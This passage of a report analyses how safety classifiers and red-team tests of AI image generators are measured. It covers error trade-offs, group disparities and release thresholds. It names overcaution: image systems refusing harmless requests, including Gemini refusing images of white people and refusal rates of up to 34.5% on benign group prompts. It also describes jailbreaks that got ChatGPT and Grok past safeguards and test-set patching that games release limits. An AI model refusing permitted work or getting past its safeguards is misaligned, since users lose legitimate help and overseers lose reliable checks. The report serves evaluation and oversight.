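OpenAI (2026) published a model card with the classifier, a document describing how it was built and tested. ROOST, a non-profit that makes free online-safety tools and helped to distribute the classifier, welcomed it as the first such card for a CSAM classifier. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) notes that the card explains why precision on a held-out test set can look very different on real traffic. An invented classifier with a TPR of 90% and an FPR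 of 0.1% shows how different:

| Share of images that are abusive | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (a balanced test set) | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |

An organisation that read only the first row would hire far too few reviewers.

The early partners' results can't be compared with each other for similar reasons. At fal, a platform for generating images and video, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, a video company, one flagged case in four led to a ban. Fal's figure covers only high-confidence flags, while invideo AI's counts bans instead of reviewers' verdicts. The two companies' users may also upload very different content.

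Low precision does less damage when a person checks each flag. OpenAI gives the classifier only to approved organisations, which must have a way to review flagged content before they report it. An image generator usually blocks a picture automatically, so a false alarm stands unless the user complains or a developer later checks a sample of blocked pictures.

### Who the errors fall on

An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. OpenAI's model card breaks down the CSAM classifier's recall by the estimated age, race and sex of the people shown. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the classifier flagged about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other reported racial groups. It therefore missed images tagged as Black two and a half to four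 times as often as those in the other groups.

If a tenth of the abusive images were tagged as Black and the classifier caught 88% of the rest, its overall recall would be 85%, and nobody looking at that figure would suspect a problem. Rodriguez and colleagues warn that, if the test set is representative, abuse of Black children could be more likely to go undetected. The cause is unknown. They also note that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, which limits what the breakdown can show about why the classifier fails. Providers of rival classifiers publish no comparable figures, so outsiders can't tell whether their classifiers do better. ROOST adds that OpenAI's classifier was also weaker on images of the youngest children.

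These errors are misses, so they don't show which groups have more false alarms. If a classifier tends to give one group's images lower scores, that group will have more misses and fewer false alarms. If the classifier is worse at telling that group's harmful images from its harmless ones, both errors can be more common. Finding out which is happening requires harmless images labelled by group.

Public evidence on false alarms is more limited. The clearest figures concern age and come from the classifier that OpenAI built to stop people editing photographs of children with the GPT-4o generator. In OpenAI's test, the classifier labelled only 77.6% of 919 photorealistic images of adults as adults, which leaves about 206 errors. It failed to detect a person in only about 20 of the 2,033 photorealistic images of adults and children, so it must have labelled at least 186 or so of the adults as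 children. That is a false positive rate of about 20%, and OpenAI says the errors are likely to affect younger-looking adults. The rate for photographs that people actually upload could be quite different, since OpenAI doesn't explain how it chose the test images. But a young-looking adult who is misclassified in one photograph will probably be misclassified in others too.

There is one well-known incident of image generators treating harmless requests differently by race, but little measurement of the problem. Cheng and colleagues cite a February 2024 report that Google's Gemini refused requests for images of white people while accepting similar requests for other groups. Their benchmark includes harmless prompts that mention religious, ethnic and other groups, and four of the five systems refused between 11% and 34.5% of them. They report only the average for the whole category, so readers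 can't tell whether a system refused prompts about some groups more often than others. Rodriguez and colleagues cite earlier research that found demographic disparities in text moderation and image filtering, and consider it reasonable to expect them in other child-safety classifiers.

OpenAI's image system cards don't report false alarms by group. The 2025 card for the GPT-4o generator has a long section on bias, but it measures who appears in the pictures when a user asks for "a doctor" or "a happy person". The test results for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't cover false alarms at all.

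A developer could measure differences between groups directly by writing harmless prompts that differ only in the group they mention and comparing how often the product blocks each version. Telling an FPR of 1% for one group from 2% for another takes about 2,300 requests per group, for the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Smaller groups need just as many requests as larger ones, and a random sample of traffic won't supply equal numbers. An overall FPR of 1% could come from 0.5% for nine-tenths of users and 5.5% for the remaining tenth.

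## How should the results bear on a decision to release?

Once a developer has measured how often its product misses violations and how often it blocks harmless requests, it can do more than release the product or cancel it. It can also move a threshold, restrict a feature, delay the release, or release and watch more closely. Different results support different choices:

| Choice | Result that would support it |
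|---|---|
| Release | A strong search of the exact release configuration finds few violations, none of them severe |
| Move a threshold | The classifier ranks violating images well above harmless ones but blocks too few of them |
| Restrict a feature | Most failures come from one feature, such as editing uploaded photographs |
| Delay | Severe failures remain, and neither a new threshold nor a restriction stops them |
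| Watch more closely | The remaining failures are mild, or the test was too small to tell how common they are |

A developer can release a model with its checks switched on and also monitor how people use it. OpenAI did this with Images 2.5. It uses reasoning models and human reviewers to review conversations afterwards for signs of biological misuse, and it sometimes suspends accounts.

### Pricing the two errors

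For a threshold, the standard method is to pick the setting with the lowest expected cost. Let m be the cost of a miss and f the cost of a false alarm. With b again for the base rate, the average cost per request is

b × (1 − TPR) × m + (1 − b) × FPR × f.

The first term is the share of requests that end in a missed violation, multiplied by m, the harm from each miss. The second is the share that end in a false alarm, multiplied by f, the harm from each false alarm. Scaling m and f by the same factor doesn't change which threshold minimizes the total, so the developer can set f to 1 and m to the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one miss.

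Suppose a classifier catches 98% of violating images and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones at a threshold of 0.2. At 0.5 those rates are 90% and 10%, and at 0.8 they are 60% and 2%. If 0.1% of live requests violate policy, a million requests include 1,000 violations. The last three columns give the total harm from misses and false alarms, measured in false alarms, under three different assumptions about how bad a miss is.

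| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Miss = 100 false alarms | Miss = 1,000 | Miss = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 299,700 | 301,700 | 319,700 | **399,700** |
| 0.5 | 100 | 99,900 | 109,900 | **199,900** | 599,900 |
| 0.8 | 400 | 19,980 | **59,980** | 419,980 | 2,019,980 |

The best threshold depends on how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. It is 0.8 if that number is below about 266, 0.5 if it is between about 266 and 2,500, and 0.2 if it is higher. Nobody can measure the number exactly, but the ranges are wide, so two people who disagree about it may still choose the same threshold.

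The base rate of policy violations has to come from live traffic. If the developer used a test set in which 5% of the images violate policy, and counted one miss as equal to 100 false alarms, the best threshold would appear to be 0.2. At the live base rate, the best threshold is 0.8. With the threshold set at 0.2, the developer would block 30% of harmless requests.

The base rate can also change. If one miss counts as much as 100 false alarms, a threshold of 0.5 becomes better than 0.8 once violations exceed about 0.27% of requests, which could happen quickly if a prompt that gets past the checks spreads on social media. Attackers learn what gets through, so the classifier's TPR may be lower in live use than in the test. The calculation is therefore worth repeating after release.

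The same reasoning works for a single image. If the image has a probability q of violating policy, letting it through has an expected cost of q × m, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × f. Blocking is cheaper when

q > f / (f + m).

If a miss is considered as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the developer should block anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being a violation. This works only if the classifier's scores are calibrated probabilities, and most classifiers need recalibrating on live traffic first.

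### Harms that people won't trade

The rule assumes that enough false alarms can outweigh a miss, which many people reject for some harms. No number of refused requests for birthday cards seems to justify one abusive image of a child. But if m is infinite, no threshold that misses anything is acceptable, and the product must block every request.

Choosing a threshold implies a judgment about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, even if the developer never states it. A developer who chooses a threshold of 0.5 over 0.2 in the example accepts 80 more misses per million requests in return for 199,800 fewer false alarms. That choice makes sense only if a miss is less than about 2,500 times as bad as a false alarm.

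A better reason to doubt the sum is that false alarms and misses harm different people. A false alarm annoys the user who made the request, while a miss can injure someone who has never used the product, such as a woman whose colleague makes a fake nude picture of her. Adding the two harms together treats thousands of small annoyances to some people as compensation for a serious injury to another.

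For harms like these, it makes more sense for the developer to set the highest miss rate it will accept, then choose the threshold that meets this limit with the fewest false alarms. If no threshold meets it, the developer has to drop the feature. OpenAI did something like this when it stopped the GPT-4o generator from editing realistic pictures of children, even though that also blocked harmless edits. The limit still implies a trade-off between misses and false alarms, but the developer can no longer raise it just because false alarms turn out to be a bigger problem than expected. For violent pictures that only the person requesting them will see, the ordinary cost rule seems adequate.

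Another option is to apply stricter safeguards than the test results require. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing risks of severe harm, sets a "High" threshold for biological capability. To test Images 2.5 against it, OpenAI adapted questions it had written for language models. The image model had to draw a picture containing its reasoning and final answer, and OpenAI graded only the answer. Neither version of the model reached this threshold or the equivalent one for cyberattacks. OpenAI still applied the biological safeguards it would use for a model that had reached the biological threshold. This seems sensible because an image model might score low only because it failed to draw its answers legibly, so a low score is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

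### What each kind of evidence can support

A lower attack success rate doesn't by itself make a product better. Chouldechova and colleagues separate three claims that a comparison of rates can involve. The descriptive claim is that fewer attacks succeeded in the test. The inferential claim is that fewer would succeed in general, which depends on how well the test represents other attacks. The evaluative claim is that the product is safer, which also depends on whether the rate captures what people mean by safety. In medicine, a treatment with a higher survival rate might not be better if its side effects are bad enough or it costs too much. For an image generator, the obvious side effect is blocking harmless requests.

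One confirmed failure proves that the failure is possible. Confirming it requires the image, the rule it breaks, the product's settings and a person to check it, but not the number of attempts. A developer who has told customers that its product can't make nude pictures of real people has to withdraw that claim after seeing one. A single failure doesn't show how often such failures happen, so its effect on the release decision should depend mainly on how severe it is.

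A fixed test set allows a comparison with the previous model because both receive the same prompts. The usual question before a release is whether the new model is worse, and a statistically insignificant difference doesn't show that it isn't. OpenAI notes that the minor regressions in its Images 2.5 results are not statistically significant. One of them is in wrongdoing, where the Flare model showed unsafe images for 3.27% of prompts, compared with 2.45% for Images 2.0. The smallest test set that fits these percentages has 245 prompts, which would mean eight unsafe images for Flare and six for Images 2.0. If no prompt failed on both models, the 95% interval for the change would run from about 2 percentage points better to nearly 4 points worse. That interval would include a failure rate more than twice as high as the previous model's, so the result would be poor evidence that the new model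 is no worse. Before the test, the developer should decide how large a regression would stop the release, then use enough prompts to detect it.

Readers can also mistake a chance difference for an improvement. OpenAI compared two new models with the old one on three outcomes, overall and in nine categories, and did not adjust its significance tests for making 60 comparisons. If the models were identical, we would expect up to about three comparisons to look significant by chance. Twelve did, so some of the improvement is almost certainly real, but any one significant result in a single category may be due to chance.

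Adaptive search shows what an attacker can get for a given amount of effort. RISE's final stage on GPT-Image-2 covered about 500 prompts, and its confirmed success rate was 3.27%, or about 16 prompts. Including strategy development, the attack took up to 4,000 calls, or roughly 250 per success, not counting any successes during development. These figures are more useful to a developer than the percentage alone, because the developer can consider who would make 4,000 requests to get 16 pictures, what that would cost, and whether anyone would notice.

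### Why 0.87% and 3.27% can't be ranked

OpenAI found that 0.87% of its test images from Images 2.0 were violating and undetected. RISE's 3.27% comes from the same generation of model, so it is tempting to conclude that a determined attacker does nearly four times as well as OpenAI's own test. The two figures differ in almost every respect:

| | OpenAI, Images 2.0 | RISE, GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|
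| Unit | Images | Prompts with at least one violation in three images |
| Content | All of OpenAI's safety categories | Nudity |
| Prompts | A fixed set designed to draw out violations | Written with the search's best strategies |
| Who decides | An automated grader | People, after a judge has flagged the image |
| Access | ChatGPT's image product | The API, which has its own moderation settings |

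Correcting two of these differences removes most of the apparent gap. RISE's rate per image lies between 1.09% (if each successful prompt produced one violating image) and 3.27% (if each produced three). In OpenAI's later test, Images 2.0 showed unsafe images for 2.07% of the sexual prompts, which falls within that range. This overlap does not show that the search achieved nothing, because OpenAI's 2.07% probably represents four images, its sexual-content policy may cover more than the explicit nudity that RISE's reviewers counted, and the remaining differences could raise or lower the figures.

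OpenAI's figure would also change with different prompts, and RISE's figure would change with a longer or shorter search, so a better attacker could exceed either one.

To compare the two methods, the developer would need a test that runs the fixed prompts and the search on the same configuration, for the same content and with the same judge, and counts single images in both. The developer could then plot confirmed violations against the number of calls. If the search finds nothing in its first 1,000 calls but finds violations steadily after that, the product resists casual misuse but not persistent attacks. Limits on repeated attempts might then help more than a stricter threshold. Neither published result accounts for the chance that the provider would notice the attack and close the account, which matters much more for an attacker who needs thousands of calls than for one who needs a few.

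### Should there be a pass mark?

A numerical release limit is a rule such as "no release if more than 1% of test images are violating and undetected". The main argument for setting one is that people judge results more honestly when they have committed to a limit in advance. Without one, a team that has promised a launch date can find a reason to accept 1.6%. A published limit also lets outsiders check whether the company kept to it. To write one down, the company has to settle the judge, the counting rule and the settings before it sees the score. OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 gives no such limit for unsafe images, so readers can't tell what result would have stopped the release.

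The same model can pass a limit on one test and fail it on another, as OpenAI's figures show. With a limit of 1%, Images 2.0 would have passed OpenAI's first test at 0.87% and failed the second at 1.64%. Images 2.5 Sunburst would have failed at 1.09%, although it did no worse than the product it replaced. A limit is meaningful only for one exact test, and even then the score needs an allowance for chance and for the judge's errors.

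A developer can also meet a limit without making the product safer. Suppose the product fails on 16 of 1,000 test prompts, a rate of 1.6%. Adding 700 mild prompts that it handles correctly lowers the rate to 0.94%. A team could do this by accident when it broadens its test to cover more of the policy. Separate limits for each category would make the dilution easier to see. They would also catch a product that does well on average but badly on one kind of harm, though each category would need enough prompts.

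It is harder to detect when a developer has patched only the test prompts. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 hostile prompts that users might plausibly send produce a violating image. The developer tests 1,000 of the prompts, finds 20 failures and blocks those 20 prompts. Its score falls from 2% to zero, but the rate among all 10,000 falls only to 1.8%. Testing with fresh prompts would reveal this, but would make it harder to compare models over time. The developer therefore needs a stable set of prompts for comparing models and an unseen set for checking whether a model meets the release limit. The unseen set should preferably be held by people who don't build the safeguards.

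Even a properly measured score on unseen prompts reflects only the attackers who wrote them. Older search methods scored zero against a strict moderation classifier that RISE later got past, so the system would have passed a limit based on those methods. If a company updates its attacker before each release, its score will sometimes get worse even though its product has improved. If the limit determines whether the product launches, the company has a reason to keep the old attacker.

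These objections are strongest when a company treats a pass as permission to release. They are weaker when the limit is used only to block a release. If a product fails a reasonable test, either the product or the test has a problem, and the company should hold the release until someone explains the result in writing. If the product passes, the company should next ask how hard the attackers tried, because the test may have been weak.

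### What outsiders found after release

Mindgard, a British company that sells red-teaming, told the BBC in June 2026 that a simple prompt could make the latest public version of ChatGPT produce graphic violence and sexualised images. The BBC withheld the prompt but saw some of the images. Its report, as republished by MyJoyOnline, describes a man with a severe head injury and a frightened young woman tied up and gagged. All the people shown were AI-generated adults. Jim Nightingale, the researcher who found the problem, said the images left him "shaken, and in tears".

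Mindgard first alerted OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply. Its researchers believe that OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they easily got round the change. After the BBC made contact, OpenAI said it had introduced "additional safeguards against this type of prompt". Further small changes to the prompt still produced concerning images. Mindgard had the same experience with an earlier finding on nude deepfakes of real people, when OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and the researchers showed the BBC a new image made another way.

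The report gives no success rate, and Mindgard has a commercial interest in finding failures. But journalists saw the images, which shows that the failure was possible. The more useful lesson is that a fix needs to be retested with variations that the people who made it haven't seen. A developer also needs someone to read outside reports, because a finding that gets only an automated reply can't affect any decision.

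In July, Mindgard reported a similar problem with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. According to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), Grok repeatedly refused when the journalists tried the prompt. Mindgard said repeated attempts can eventually succeed and shared a video of the attack working. Both accounts can be true because an attack that rarely works on a single try can still succeed over many. A developer who tries a reported prompt a few times and sees only refusals has therefore not shown the report is wrong.

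The Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, tested six image generators for a different harm in the spring of 2026. It asked them for fake election material, and all six produced some. The images included a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a false federal memo about ineligible voters. The researchers ran the prompts again in October, shortly before the midterm elections. Ahmed and Doyle found in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (2026) that only one company had made real safety improvements.

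That company was OpenAI. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that ChatGPT consistently answered the election-fraud prompts with cartoons, where it had occasionally produced realistic fakes before. Two other products had got worse. Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled. Google's Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images. *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Gemini's images were more realistic than in the spring but still had an invisible watermark, and that the other three products had changed little.

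A single changed answer in this comparison may be chance. If Meta AI refused the executive order prompt half the time in both months, a refusal in April followed by a picture in October would happen one time in four even if the product hadn't changed. ChatGPT's improvement is more convincing because it held across several prompts.

The Brennan Center also found two problems that a test of a single configuration would miss. In the first round, a slower version of ChatGPT would produce the fake memo only with a mark saying it was fictional, while the fast version removed the mark on request. By October, the fast version drew a cartoon and the slow one refused. The other problem arose when two companies' products were used in sequence. Runway, a generator of images and video, left out the incriminating detail from one scene, and Gemini then added it. Each company could have passed its own test,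 because neither product made the whole fake from a written request.

NewsGuard's results differ widely from OpenAI's own. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new generator produced images spreading false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.5, Sunburst showed unsafe images for 0.35% of political prompts. Chance can't explain a gap that wide. OpenAI's policy may allow many of the pictures that NewsGuard counted, in which case the remedy would be a new policy. OpenAI's grader may overlook them, which would call for a better grader, or its political prompts may be easier to block, which would call for a better test set. The developer has to look at the pictures to find out which explanation is right before deciding what to change.

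*Fake Image Factories*, a much older test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, tried 40 prompts on several popular generators and got election disinformation in 41% of cases. The difference between 41% and 80% doesn't establish a trend, because the prompts, products and criteria all changed. These percentages also don't measure harm to an election. As EconoTimes notes, the Brennan Center's tests don't show how many voters saw such images or whether the images affected anyone's vote.

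### What the law requires and forbids

Few laws specify how developers must test image generators. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act comes closest. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing, but the Act sets no maximum attack success rate. Whether the requirement applies depends largely on the computation used to train the model, because the Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations.

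American rules cover AI-generated images more than the testing of image generators. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request, but it doesn't require anyone to test a generator before release. California's AI Transparency Act, as Ahmed describes it, requires companies to attach information about an image's origin and to offer free tools for detecting AI-made media. After the act took effect, the Brennan Center found that chatbots still failed to recognise AI-generated images.

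UK law gives developers a more direct reason to keep test records. Since 29 June 2026, section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it an offence to make, adapt or supply something for use as a generator of "purported intimate images", which include fake nudes of real people. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. The offence depends on whether a reasonable person would consider that the defendant made or supplied the product for that use. Defendants have a defence if they prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent its use for making such images without the person's consent.

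The Act doesn't define reasonable steps by a test method or a failure rate, so the courts will have to decide what is enough. Records showing that a company tested thoroughly, made repairs and retested should help its defence, though evidence that it ignored failures it found would presumably hurt it. It is also unclear whether a general-purpose generator with some safeguards would fall under the offence.

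Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the one category in which the test itself may be a crime. UK law bans creating or possessing it, including AI-generated images, and has made no exception for developers checking their own products. The UK government acknowledged in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) that this liability prevented developers from testing for safety. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that most companies have had to rely on "indirect and imperfect methods".

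Measuring a direct attack success rate for CSAM would mean generating illegal images, so it can't lawfully be done without special permission. An adaptive search would be especially unsuitable, because it would reward the prompts that produced those images. A table of safety results may therefore lack a row for CSAM only because nobody was allowed to run the test. OpenAI's results for Images 2.5 have no separate row for it, although OpenAI says it runs multiple evaluation systems for higher-risk categories involving minors.

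The 2026 Act creates a route to such permission, called the technology testing defence. It lets ministers authorise testing through regulations, so that testers commit no offence. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) specifies the draft affirmative procedure, which means Parliament must approve the regulations before ministers can make them. According to the *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025), the defence covers tests for CSAM, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images.

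The government said possible testers include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes abuse images online. AISI expects only a few organisations to be authorised, under strict conditions. A group of experts is to help design the safeguards, including measures to prevent leaks of illegal images and to support the researchers who must view them. The power allows testing but does not require it. Campaigners wanted mandatory safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*.

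A developer can't rely on the Act's defence until regulations are in force that cover both the organisation and the kind of test it plans to run. Even then, a UK authorisation would be no defence if the test broke another country's law.

Section 72 of the Act adds a further risk for testers by making it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning a program or service made or adapted to create child abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years. The section was not yet in force in the August 2026 text of the Act. The UK government's factsheet on the new measures, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), says the offence targets offenders who optimise models for this purpose and "will not criminalise AI developers". But a researcher who fine-tuned an open generator to test how easily people could misuse it might well have adapted a CSA image-generator within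 the meaning of the section. The factsheet says ministers could use the testing defence to let relevant organisations possess such models to examine what they can do. Anyone else would have to avoid that experiment.
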